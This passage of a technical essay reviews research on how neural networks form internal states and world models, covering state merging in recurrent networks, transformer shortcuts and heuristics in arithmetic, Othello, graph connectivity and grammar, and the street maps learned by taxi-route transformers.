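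### From a tree to an automaton

Van Rossem and Saxe used recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden vector, from each step to the next:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)  and  y_t = g(h_t)

Here x_t is the new symbol, h_t is the hidden vector after it, and y_t is the output. The functions f and g are the same at every step, so if two histories leave the network with the same hidden vector, the same later symbols will produce the same outputs after either history. The researchers counted two histories as one state if their vectors were nearly identical.

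The main network had 100 hidden units and small initial weights. It trained on every string of up to ten digits, using plain gradient descent without weight decay or other regularisation. At first it had few states, because the small weights barely separated one string from another. The states then multiplied into a complete tree that fitted the training data. As the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, until every further digit led back to a state the network already had. At that point the loss fell for all longer strings at once, and the network went on to solve strings of 10,000 digits.

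The average distance between hidden vectors grew throughout training, so the merging was not a side effect of all the vectors shrinking together. As in grokking, the network learned separate answers first and a general algorithm afterwards, but merging began about as soon as the network had fitted its data rather than after a long delay.

### Why states merge

Van Rossem and Saxe use continuity to explain why states merge even though training never rewards the network for using fewer of them. Continuity means that a small change in the hidden vector produces only a small change in the output. Suppose that the strings 01 and 10 have nearby vectors and should both give an output of 1, but the network outputs 1 for 01 and only 0.6 for 10. Moving the vector for 10 towards the vector for 01 also moves its output towards 1, and this is sometimes the fastest way for gradient descent to lower the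 loss.

To work out when two histories merge completely, they modelled a pair of nearby vectors that training can move freely. The squared distance between the vectors at the end of training is

d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

B measures how much the correct outputs differ after the two histories, across all the continuations in the training data. A is the squared distance at the start minus a term that grows with the number of continuations and with how strongly the outputs respond to a change in the hidden vector. If B is 0 and A is −2, then d² = −1 + 1 = 0 and the histories merge. If B is 1 and A is still −2, d² is about 0.41, so the histories stay apart, as they should when their correct outputs differ. If B is 0 but A is +2, d² is 2, and the histories stay apart although the task does not require it.

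For a network that starts with small weights, the condition for merging becomes roughly this: the correct outputs must agree after every continuation in the data, and

C < N·G^(n−m)

N is the number of continuations in the data for the pair. G, which is less than 1, is the average factor by which one step of the untrained network multiplies the distance between two vectors. The shorter history has length m, and the shortest continuation has length n, which is 0 here because the network also gives an output straight after the history. C is an unknown constant that depends on the network's design.

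Long histories merge more easily because each step shrinks the distance between their vectors, so they start closer together. When G is 0.1, the right-hand side is 511 × 10², or 51,100, for two histories of two digits, which have 511 continuations within the ten-digit limit. For two histories of eight digits, it is 7 × 10⁸, or 700 million, even though they have only seven continuations. With larger initial weights and a G of 0.9, the right-hand side for the eight-digit pair would be only about 16.

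The experiments matched the main predictions. All 103,460 pairs of histories that merged agreed on every future output, and pairs that included a very short history did not merge. When the team varied the initial weights and the amount of data, every network fitted its training strings. But accuracy on strings of 100 digits jumped from chance (50%) to 100% once the initial weights were small enough and there was enough data.

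The same theory may explain why the tree appears. The network applies f once for every digit, so a change in its weights tends to move the vector of a long history faster than that of a short one. The vectors of two histories of different lengths can therefore move apart before they merge. Van Rossem and Saxe saw this early separation more often in pairs whose lengths differed more.

### How far merging goes

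The finished network had far more than two states. About a million pairs of the 2,047 histories have the same parity, so if the count of merged pairs comes from a single run, only about a tenth of those pairs merged. The extra states did no harm, because the network's automaton reduced to the two-state one when the researchers applied a standard procedure that combines equivalent states. A network can therefore behave coherently while holding many copies of the same state, provided the copies always lead to the same outputs.

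According to the theory, longer training would not remove these copies. The vectors of two agreeing histories approach each other at a rate proportional to the squared difference between their outputs, so they stop approaching once the outputs match. For the same reason, a network whose initial weights are too large should keep its tree however long it trains. Van Rossem and Saxe left out weight decay to isolate the effect of gradient descent, so their results don't show whether weight decay would eventually merge the remaining copies.

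The result extends beyond parity. The team trained networks on tasks defined by randomly generated automata with up to seven states and found similar behaviour. Merging also occurred with a different type of hidden unit, and even when they added a jump to the output function, though training became noisier.

In a world model, this mechanism could correct errors of compression, such as a duplicate of junction B in the three-junction town. But the condition covers only the continuations in the training data. Junctions A and B differ only in what is possible two moves ahead. If every training route stopped after one more move, the condition would also allow A and B to merge, which is an error of distinction. Parity avoids this problem because the output after each digit already identifies the state.

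Merging also depends on recurrence. It produces a finite automaton because the network repeatedly applies the same function to its own hidden vector. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually with different weights, and processes all positions in a string in parallel. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on subtraction modulo 96 and found no clear merging in its hidden activity. Its attention patterns did separate and then merge, but this depended on how close two patterns had to be to count as one state. With a much larger or smaller threshold, the count was either one or the maximum throughout. Earlier work had found that transformers trained on parity generalise to somewhat longer strings, but not to strings of arbitrary length.

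### The shortcuts that transformers learn

Transformers can still track states, but by other methods. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a solution that reproduces an automaton's states over a string of length T with far fewer than T layers.

One kind of shortcut combines instructions instead of following them in order. In the parity task, a 1 means "flip the state" and a 0 means "keep it". For the string 1101, one layer can combine the first two digits into "keep" and the last two into "flip", and the next layer can combine these into "flip". Each layer doubles the length covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 digits. Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can represent a shortcut of this kind for every finite automaton.

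Many automata allow even shallower shortcuts, whose depth does not grow with the length of the string. For parity, one layer can add up the 1s with attention and then determine whether the total is odd. Some tasks, such as keeping track of five objects as they are rearranged, have no such shortcut unless a widely held conjecture about computational complexity is false.

Such shortcuts can be exactly right up to a given length, so they need not be heuristics, though learned ones often are. The team trained transformers on 19 automata with random strings of length 100. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs predicted more than 99% of the states correctly on new strings of the same kind. But training was unstable, and in some runs accuracy fell again as training continued.

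The parity networks failed when the team changed the proportion of 1s or made the strings longer. Their accuracy dropped on totals that had been rare in training, as one would expect from a network that counts the 1s and has to memorise which totals are odd. A million random strings of 100 digits will almost never include a total above 80, so training would not teach such a network that 83 is odd. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, stayed perfect in the same tests. Counting may be a sound general method, but the counting network also relies on a memorised table, and ordinary test strings rarely have totals outside it.

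### Whether one strategy replaces another

If transformers behaved like the networks that grok, they might start with a partial method and later replace it with a better one. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied how transformers' strategies develop by training GPT-2 and Pythia models, some already trained on text, to track three or five objects through 100 rearrangements.

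Every rearrangement is even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. The parity of the current order is therefore the same kind of quantity as in the streaming task, and a transformer can compute it by counting the odd rearrangements. The parity rules out half the possible orders. With three objects, three of the six orders remain, so a network that computes only the parity can pick the correct one a third of the time.

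Each network learned one of two methods. In what Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm, successive layers combine longer and longer stretches of the sequence, as in the flip-and-keep example. In the parity-associative algorithm, early layers compute the parity, and the network works out the rest of the order separately, also by combining stretches. To identify these methods, the team trained classifiers to read the order or its parity from the network's internal activity, and ran experiments that replaced the activity for one sequence with that for another. They found no sign that any network updated the state one step at a time. They warn that their tests can rule out methods but cannot fully establish which one a network uses.

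Networks with the parity method learned in two phases. They first got the parity right over all 100 positions, then learned the exact order. They kept the parity heuristic and built the rest of the solution around it, although the two phases look like an algorithm replacing a heuristic. In longer sequences, the parity stayed accurate past the point where the order became unreliable. Networks with the associative algorithm learned parity and order together. They tended to converge faster, reach a lower loss and perform better on longer sequences, though they too failed abruptly not far from the training length.

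The same kinds of network could therefore learn a better solution, but those that had started with parity did not switch to it. The team could tell which method a network would end up with from its errors after 10,000 steps, about 7% of a full run by their settings. The runs ended after 20 passes over the data, so the networks might still have switched much later. In an extreme example of a parity-first solution, from one pilot run in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026), accuracy on the exact state fell below 98% at position 9, while accuracy on parity held until position 91.

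Li and colleagues found that chance and earlier training both influenced which method a model learned. Changing only the order of the training examples could change the method. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative algorithm and the parity method. Pythia models mostly learned the associative algorithm if they had already trained on text, and the parity method if they had not. Model size made little difference. Training on parity alone beforehand led even the pretrained Pythia models to the parity method, whereas training first to predict artificial documents with recurring topics led untrained models to the associative algorithm. Starting with short sequences and lengthening them had no clear effect on the choice, but it showed early which method a network had learned, because only networks with the associative algorithm could go from 25 positions to 50 without further training.

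Nobody yet has a general account of this choice. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) leaves open, for further research, when training favours algebraic shortcuts over step-by-step or parallel methods. Transformers may not form separate states at all, even on tasks with only a few states. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) studied small transformers trained on random processes with four hidden states and found evidence of a smooth representation of what would come next, without four distinct regions that the network could reuse as states.

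### Bringing back the step-by-step update

Recurrent models keep their advantage over transformers in more recent tests. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks into four levels by how a program changes its variables. From easiest to hardest, the levels are setting a variable once, overwriting it with a new value, changing it in terms of its old value (as parity does), and copying or swapping variables. When trained directly on these tasks, models with recurrent parts generalised fully to longer sequences at the first three levels and partly at the fourth, while transformers failed to generalise even at the first. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models handled the first two levels well, but on the other two their accuracy fell as sequences grew, to almost zero on the hardest problems. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear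 RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) wrote rearrangements as computer code that only occasionally printed the state. Suitable recurrent networks again succeeded where transformers failed.

Developers can restore some of the recurrence. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out the intermediate states and attend mainly to recent symbols. These networks learned the step-by-step solution and stayed accurate on longer strings and on strings with unusual proportions of 1s. Another approach is the looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly. Looped transformers can solve longer problems than they trained on, but according to *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) they eventually fail at extreme lengths.

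*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds a training objective that teaches a transformer to make its next internal state predictable from the current one. A small recurrent network learns alongside it to predict each state from the one before. On a task that involved rearranging five objects, the recurrent network kept tracking their order on sequences longer than those used in training. The added objective, rather than longer training on the original one, encouraged the model to form a reusable state.

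## Whether heuristics are replaced as memorised tables are

According to premise 3, a general algorithm can replace heuristics as it replaces a memorised table in grokking. But a table fails on unseen cases of the usual kind, whereas a heuristic gets most of them right. If a model keeps receiving new examples, as language models mostly do, a table leaves the loss high until the model learns something better. A heuristic keeps the loss low on new examples too, so training exerts less pressure to change it.

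Weight decay also puts less pressure on heuristics than on memorised tables. Varma and colleagues left these intermediate circuits out of their theory, but their argument about weight norms extends to them. In the earlier illustration, a network needed a squared norm of 0.5 for each memorised example and 400 for the general rule. Suppose it could also use a heuristic that needs a squared norm of 50, and memorise only the exceptions.

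| What the network would otherwise use | Training examples at which the general rule becomes cheaper |
|---|---|
| A table of every example | 800 |
| A heuristic with 10% exceptions | 7,000 |
| A heuristic with 1% exceptions | 70,000 |
| A heuristic with no exceptions in the data | never |

The figures are invented, but the order would be the same for any heuristic that needs only small weights. If the training data contain no exceptions to the heuristic, weight decay favours it however large the dataset is.

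### Arithmetic by many small rules

Language models appear to do arithmetic with heuristics of this kind. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models: two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number was a single token.

To find the relevant circuit, they ran a model on one problem, replaced one component's output with its output on a different problem, and measured how much the answer shifted. The circuit they found in the smaller Llama model reproduced 96% of the full model's performance. A few attention units copied the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and layers of neurons then produced the answer. About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for each of the four operations.

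An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to a simple pattern. One neuron was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the answers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. When the problem is 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the top answer.

Nikankin and colleagues checked this by switching neurons off. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern cut accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and cut it less on other problems. For a particular problem, switching off the neurons whose patterns fitted it lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated patterns.

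This circuit is much more compact than a table, which would need about 500,000 entries to cover every addition with a total of 1,000 or less. But it is not a general algorithm either. The Llama model still gets some problems wrong, unlike the pizza networks, whose circles failed alone but made no mistakes together. On average, the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, so a lack of relevant heuristics did not cause the errors. Instead, the neurons gave the correct answers to those problems slightly less support in total.

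Pythia's training checkpoints are public, so the team could check whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism or were being replaced by a later one. They examined the model every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000. The final set of heuristics built up gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that remained at the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so there was no sign of a second mechanism that could do the arithmetic alone.

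Over 120,000 steps, training refined the heuristics but did not replace them. This result comes from one model, and a general algorithm might have needed longer to develop. The way these models read numbers may also matter, since people add long numbers digit by digit, but a model that receives 226 as one token has no separate digits to work with. Nikankin and colleagues say that models that read single digits might behave differently, and that it is unclear whether regularisation, such as weight decay, would help.

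### A board state built from local rules

The Othello model is a harder case because it uses heuristics and also represents the board, although it was trained only on sequences of moves. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, followed up an earlier finding that the model computes the full state of the board. According to the essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, simple linear classifiers can read the contents of the squares from the model's internal activity with 99.5% accuracy if they distinguish the pieces by player ("mine" and "yours") instead of by colour. The model also uses this information. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, edited the activity to represent a different position, and the model then predicted almost only moves that were legal in the new position.

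None of this shows how the model works out the state of the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argues that it uses many rules about small groups of squares, like the rule about A4 described earlier, but the post does not rule out that the model also uses a single compact algorithm.

The model first works out who owns each square, using fallible rules, but the rules it then uses to choose a move look different. A move in Othello is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and one of the player's own. There are 1,036 such arrangements, and in three of the model's eight layers the researchers found neurons that detect 75% of them almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) above 0.99. Each arrangement is an exact condition for a legal move, so this part of the model resembles the rules of Othello written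 out case by case.

A reader who commented on the post questions whether a list of local checks is evidence against an algorithm. A short program that loops over the board would also turn into a mass of local checks if a machine ran all its steps at once. On this view, the rules amount to an algorithm if a short description could generate them all. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* sets a stricter test, which is whether the model could adapt to a new situation such as a ten-by-ten board. The Othello model has no tokens for the extra squares, so nobody can test it on such a board directly.

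Either way, longer training may not lead this model to a better method. The obvious method is to update the board after each move, which can take 60 sequential steps, but the model has only eight layers. Another commenter thinks a bag of heuristics may be close to the best solution for a network of this shape. The model's top prediction is also illegal only about once in 10,000 times, which leaves very little room for improvement.

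### A heuristic that the training data keep alive

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, worked out exactly how a network's limits can preserve a heuristic. Their task uses graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) with links between some of them. The network must decide, for every pair of nodes, whether a route connects them.

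The input is a table A with a 1 for each pair of linked nodes and for each node paired with itself, and 0 elsewhere. An entry in the matrix power A^k is above zero exactly when a route of at most k steps joins its two nodes, so a high enough power solves the task.

Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer that keeps the output of each layer beside the earlier ones instead of adding them up. Its attention multiplies three copies of what it has so far, so if a layer receives A^m, it can produce

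A^m · A^m · A^m = A^(3m)

Each layer triples the number of steps the network can cover. A two-layer network (L = 2) starts with routes of one step, then covers three steps after the first layer and nine after the second. It can therefore connect the ends of a ten-node chain, which are nine steps apart, but not those of an eleven-node chain, which are ten steps apart and whose entry in A⁹ is still 0.

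The diameter of a graph is the largest number of steps between any two connected nodes, counting along the shortest route. Ye and colleagues proved that a network with L layers can solve every graph with a diameter of up to 3^L. They also proved that any L-layer network without negative weights gets some graph with a diameter of 3^L + 1 wrong. For two layers, 23 nodes are enough to build such a graph. If the network ever treats two separate parts of a graph as connected, keeping only the few links that cause the mistake and joining unused nodes into a chain of 3^L + 1 steps gives a graph of the right diameter with the same mistake. If it never does, information cannot travel more than 3^L steps.

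Trained networks hit the same limit even when their weights are unrestricted. A two-layer network was more than 99% accurate for nodes up to nine steps apart and unreliable beyond that.

### The competition between the two channels

The names of the nodes carry no information, so a network should treat all nodes alike. Ye and colleagues proved that if each layer does this, its weights W split into two parts, which they call channels:

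W = P ⊗ I + Q ⊗ J

I is a table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, J is a table of 1s, and ⊗ means that W consists of blocks, each a scaled copy of I or J. P and Q contain the scaling factors. The I channel compares the neighbours of two nodes one by one and carries out the tripling. The J channel multiplies the two nodes' neighbour counts, regardless of which neighbours they have. This is a heuristic, because two nodes with many links in a random graph are probably connected.

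The heuristic can easily score unconnected nodes higher than connected ones. If ten nodes are all linked to one another, each has ten neighbours, counting itself. Two nodes from separate groups of this kind score 10 × 10 = 100, although no route joins them. The two ends of a chain are connected but score only 2 × 2 = 4.

Whether training strengthens or weakens the heuristic depends on a balance. Suppose that strengthening it would raise the scores of all pairs equally. Each unconnected pair then pushes against it with a force of 1, and each connected pair pushes for it with a force of

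(1 − p)/p

where p is the probability of a connection that the network currently predicts. For a connected pair with p = 0.99, the force is about 0.01. With p = 0.01 it is 99, enough to balance 99 unconnected pairs.

Early in training, p is low for most connected pairs, so both channels grow. The algorithm then raises p for the pairs within its reach, and these stop strengthening the heuristic. If nearly all connected pairs are within reach, the unconnected pairs then shrink the heuristic, and under the team's assumptions it ends at exactly zero, with or without a penalty on the weights. But the algorithm can't raise p for connected pairs beyond the network's reach, so these keep strengthening the heuristic for as long as training lasts.

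The team first saw the failure in standard two-layer transformers trained on random graphs of 20 nodes. The transformers were almost perfect on new random graphs but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-node chains, even though they should be able to handle paths of nine steps. Adding layers and trying many other settings did not help. When the team trained the same kind of network only on graphs with a diameter of at most nine, it solved the chains.

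In a one-layer version, the heuristic's share of the weights rose and then fell during ordinary training. When the training data contained no graphs beyond the network's capacity, the heuristic never grew, and the algorithm's share came close to 100%. A few such graphs did no harm, because the network still solved the chains as long as the algorithm's share stayed above roughly 90%. But the network failed on longer chains when its training graphs were too easy, with diameters of at most two, even though a one-layer network can handle a diameter of three.

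In this task, a heuristic can be temporary or a permanent part of the solution, depending on the data. Where it is permanent, training longer on the same data would not remove it, because it lowers the loss.

### From word order to grammar

The clearest cases of a heuristic being replaced late in training come from grammar. To turn "the dog will chase the cat that can swim" into a question, a network can move the first auxiliary verb to the front, giving "will the dog chase the cat that can swim?" This linear rule depends only on word order. It fails on "the dog that can swim will bark", which it turns into "can the dog that swim will bark?" The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which works for both sentences. If the training questions are all of the first kind, both rules fit them perfectly.

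*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that transformers strongly prefer the linear rule. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found that such experiments had ended training too early, when accuracy levelled off on familiar kinds of sentence. They continued for 300,000 steps, and average accuracy on the unfamiliar kind rose from under 40% to almost 90%. On a second task, where a verb must agree with its subject rather than the nearest noun, it rose from under 50% to almost 80%. The training loss had been flat since about step 10,000. They called this late improvement structural grokking.

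Whether a network learned the hierarchical rule depended on its depth. Among networks with two to ten layers, most runs at intermediate depths learned it, while very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never did. Training loss did not predict success, since it was similar in all of them. Neither did the size of the weights, which grew in every network and was largest, per layer, in shallow ones that never learned the rule.

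The argument above implies that a network should never abandon a heuristic that has no exceptions. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why one might. These networks had to predict every word of every sentence, and the phrase structure that the hierarchical rule needs may also be the simplest way to predict the rest of the sentence. Networks trained on the same sentences with other objectives often failed to learn the hierarchical rule. The team also compared artificial hierarchical and linear grammars, and scored each on simplicity and fit to the data. Transformers tended to learn the hierarchical rule when the hierarchical grammar scored higher, and failed to learn it in one case where the linear grammar scored higher.

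But the linear rule did not disappear from these networks. Ahuja and colleagues removed attention units from saved checkpoints to see whether a smaller network inside would follow one rule consistently. They could extract a smaller network that followed the linear rule from about step 6,000, and one that followed the hierarchical rule from about step 9,000, when the whole network got only 5% of the unfamiliar questions right. They could still extract both for most of the rest of training, even as the whole network came to follow the hierarchical rule more closely. In modular addition, by contrast, cleanup removed the memorised answers.

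Exceptions in the data had a much stronger effect than training time. The team added 10,000 questions that only the hierarchical rule gets right to the original 100,000 examples. The network then generalised within a few thousand steps, and all 128 attempts to extract a linear network from it failed.

### Why some runs never settle

Training sentences from a different task can determine which rule a network learns. In the question experiments, the networks were also trained to copy statements, some of which had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "the dog that can swim will bark". In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) varied the mix of statements and trained 50 networks on each mix. When no statements had such a clause, all 50 networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule for questions. When all of them did, the networks strongly tended to learn it.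 Such a clause can separate a subject from its verb by any number of words, which makes word order a poor guide to which verb belongs to the subject.

Mixtures of the two kinds of statement made training unstable. Accuracy on familiar questions was perfect in every run, but accuracy on unfamiliar ones often rose and fell until the end of training. In the runs that settled, accuracy on unfamiliar questions ended close to either 0% or 100%, and with some mixtures the outcome depended on the random seed. Qin and colleagues argue that competition between the two rules produces structural grokking. When all the statements were of one kind, networks learned one rule or the other without a gradual transition.

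Variety in the data had a separate effect. The team counted the different sentence structures in the copied statements, using only statements with a clause in the middle. With fewer than five structures, networks applied the hierarchical rule to those structures but could not extend it to others. With five to 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, networks reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. But when 99% of the statements had no clause in the middle, more variety in the remaining 1% made networks settle on the linear rule. Variety therefore discourages memorising, but it can entrench a heuristic as easily as a general rule. This weakens the suggestion that a smaller and more varied set of games would make the Othello model grok.

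A heuristic can also grow into the general solution instead of being replaced by a separate algorithm. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on artificial sequences generated from trees, in which distant symbols are related through higher branches. The networks first learned relations between nearby symbols, then added longer-range ones level by level until they approximated the exact method of inference.

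### When an early shortcut gets in the way

Other early solutions make later learning harder. In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) compared two transformers, BERT and ALBERT, on chains of small equations, each defining a new variable from the one before. The equations appeared in shuffled order. BERT has different weights in each layer, while ALBERT, a looped version of BERT, reuses a single layer.

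BERT and ALBERT both learned to solve chains of four equations. On longer chains, ALBERT generalised, while BERT did no better than chance on the fifth and sixth variables. In a small ALBERT, each equation attended mainly to the one before it, as a step-by-step solution would require. In the later layers of a small BERT, attention went mostly to a single token in the first equation. Redman and colleagues interpret BERT's pattern as a shortcut, though they did not test whether the attention patterns cause the difference in generalisation.

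They then trained the small networks on part of a larger task and added the rest in stages. ALBERT did about as well as an ALBERT trained on the full task from the start, which got the fifth variable right about 85% of the time. BERT did worse than a BERT trained on the full task from the start. Redman and colleagues conclude that BERT's early shortcut had become entrenched. Each stage lasted only 100 passes over the data in their main experiments, so a much longer final stage might have changed the result.

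### What makes a heuristic temporary

Premise 3 is therefore true only if the network can run the general algorithm on its training cases. Otherwise, training on them may reinforce the heuristic indefinitely, as it did in the graph task. Depth alone does not guarantee that the network can run the algorithm, since the deepest grammar networks did worse than those of medium depth.

For a heuristic to be replaced, it must also put the network at a disadvantage during training. This happens most reliably when the training data include a steady supply of examples that the heuristic gets wrong. The disadvantage can also be indirect, as when a network has to learn phrase structure to predict the rest of a sentence, but in that case the change came late, varied between runs and left the old rule in the weights. Exceptions that appear only in the test set make no difference.

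Arithmetic in language models seems to meet the second condition, since the heuristics produce errors that raise the loss. Nobody has established whether those models could learn a general method for numbers encoded as single tokens, or whether sums are common enough in their training text for the errors to matter. The Othello model may not meet either condition. It may have too few layers to update the board move by move, and its heuristics barely raise the loss, since only one in 10,000 of its predictions is illegal.

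## Models trained on streets, games and orbits: is the map incoherent, and does training mend it?

Premise 4 is that the data, objective and budget of sequence models allow a pressure towards simpler solutions to take effect. The taxi models are a good test because researchers can compare what a model has learned with the true street map.

### Good directions from an impossible map

Vafa and colleagues started from records of Manhattan taxi rides in early 2014. They represented the island as 4,580 junctions joined by 9,846 streets, each with one of eight compass directions. The models were trained without the map, on sequences that each list the starting junction, the destination, the moves in order and an end marker.

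The team made three datasets from this map and trained a separate transformer on each. The first contains 2.9 million shortest routes. The second contains 31 million routes that are shortest once random delays are added to the streets to imitate traffic. The third contains 91 million random walks from junction to junction.

All three models did very well on ordinary tests. Their top choice for the next move was legal almost every time, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest. The team then measured the two kinds of error introduced earlier, compression errors and distinction errors.

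The compression test takes two routes to the same situation, samples continuations that the model allows after one, and checks whether the model also allows them after the other. A pair fails if the model rejects any sampled continuation, and the score is the share of pairs that pass.

The distinction test compares drives that end at different junctions, such as A and B in the three-junction town, where "east, east" is possible only from A. Suppose a model allows both "east, east" and "west" from A, but neither from B. Its recall is 1, because these two continuations include the only one that is actually possible from A but not from B. Its precision is 1/2, because the other, "west", isn't possible from A.

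| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with delays | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model almost never confused two different situations, but half the time it treated two routes to the same situation differently. These scores depend on the probability threshold above which a move counts as allowed. Lowering the threshold from 1% to one in a million raises the random-walk model's compression score to 0.99 but reduces its distinction recall to 0.11, because too many moves then count as allowed.

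Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied. Their procedure used real streets wherever it could and invented one only when a route made an illegal move. The random-walk model's map still had streets that ran east though labelled north-west, and flyovers above other streets. As a check, the team took routes from the true map, inserted random errors at the same rate as the model's, and drew a map from those. It was much closer to the real one.

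Forced detours stopped the models from completing many rides. The team sometimes replaced a model's chosen move with the legal move it ranked lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination. With 10% of moves replaced, the shortest-path model completed only 6% of its rides. The random-walk model completed all of its rides at that rate, but only 51% with 75% of moves replaced.

None of these comparisons varied training time. The random-walk model made one pass over its data, and the model trained with delays made five. The team trained the shortest-path model until it overfitted and kept the checkpoint that did best on held-out routes, a standard practice that would miss grokking because grokking happens after overfitting.

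### An accurate map in the same network

Beckmann and colleagues examined the random-walk model's internal activity and found a largely accurate map. For each junction, they averaged the activity over many visits and subtracted the overall average. This gave a direction in the space of possible activity, and the strength of the activity along that direction indicates how strongly the model represents the taxi as being at that junction. On new rides, this method located the taxi correctly at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of junctions.

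The model's activity also represented the streets. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers to predict, from that activity, which junction each legal move would lead to. The classifiers were right 89.2% of the time for junctions left out of their training.

A classifier can find information that a model never uses, so the team also edited the model's activity. When a taxi was one move from its destination, they changed the position encoded in the activity to another junction, also one move away but in a different direction. The model then chose the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 trials. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in only 8% of trials when the team used random junctions instead.

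The model keeps a running estimate of its position instead of recomputing it from the list of moves. When the team erased the positions stored at earlier steps of rides of 27 to 34 moves, the accuracy of the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping the last six stored positions raised accuracy to 91.7%. This partly answers the doubt in earlier sections about whether a transformer can update a state as it goes, at least for a task where recent positions contain most of the information it needs.

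A separate part of the model's activity indicates the direction of the destination, with a typical error of 18°. Without it, the model still made legal moves more than 99% of the time, but it reached the destination on only 23% of the longest rides, down from 94%. The model's ability to follow the streets is therefore separate from its ability to head toward the destination.

### Why it still takes illegal turns

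Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to the way the model stores junctions. It represents each of the 4,516 junctions as a direction, and these directions lie mostly within a space of 244 dimensions, so they overlap, which is called superposition. On average, a junction's direction is 48° from its nearest neighbour. A signal of 500 for the true junction therefore also produces a signal of 500 × cos 48° ≈ 335 for that neighbour, leaving the true junction ahead by 165. If the signal weakens to 200, the lead shrinks to 66, and a much smaller disturbance can make the wrong junction's signal the strongest.

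The signal weakens most when a ride has already lasted at least 60 moves and the destination is still at least 20 moves away. This describes 0.1% of the situations in ordinary rides, but 5.4% of those in the rides used to draw the map, which join random pairs of junctions. It also accounts for 57% of the illegal moves in those rides.

Many of these mix-ups do no harm. Junctions with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, so a model that mistakes one for the other usually still makes a legal move. It can then recover its position from the previous few steps.

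To test this explanation, the team added the correct position signal after every move and repeated the original tests.

| Test | Model alone | With the correct position added |
|---|---|---|
| Long rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides completed despite detours at 75% of moves | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.52 | 0.69 |

Vafa and colleagues had measured 51% on the detour test, with a standard error of 5 points. The gains support the explanation, but the correction requires someone outside the model to know where the taxi is. Even with the correction, 28% of the detour rides failed, so improving the position signal at that one layer doesn't fully fix the problem.

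The model can fail the compression test even when it has correctly identified the junction. In 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same place, its internal position was correct after both routes every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures came later, during the continuation. When the team kept the routes the same and moved the destination from 1–4 moves away to 61–99, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

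This is partly because small error rates compound over many moves. A pair passes only if the model gives every move in 30 sampled continuations a probability above 1%. If each continuation has 85 moves, and each move independently has a 99.9% chance of exceeding that threshold, only about 8% of pairs will pass.

The world model's internal activity represents the two histories alike, as the definition of coherence requires, but its predictions for them differ. The original question was partly misplaced for this model, because its map is already mostly right. It needs to keep track of its place on that map during unusual rides. Losing its place is still a serious fault for anyone who wants directions, and a pressure towards simpler solutions may not fix it, since packing many junctions into a small space is itself a way of simplifying.

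### What improved during training

Beckmann and colleagues also trained a smaller random-walk model for 300,000 steps and examined its checkpoints. This is the most direct evidence on whether longer training fixes this kind of model, but it comes from a single run.

| Step | Junctions with the right set of legal moves | Junctions located reliably | Streets recovered | Long rides with no illegal move | Detour rides completed |
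|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 8.8% | 20.5% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 71.1% | 59.4% | 48.5% | 29.0% |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 97.6% | 74.9% | 87.0% | 59.5% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 82.6% | 95.0% | 77.0% |

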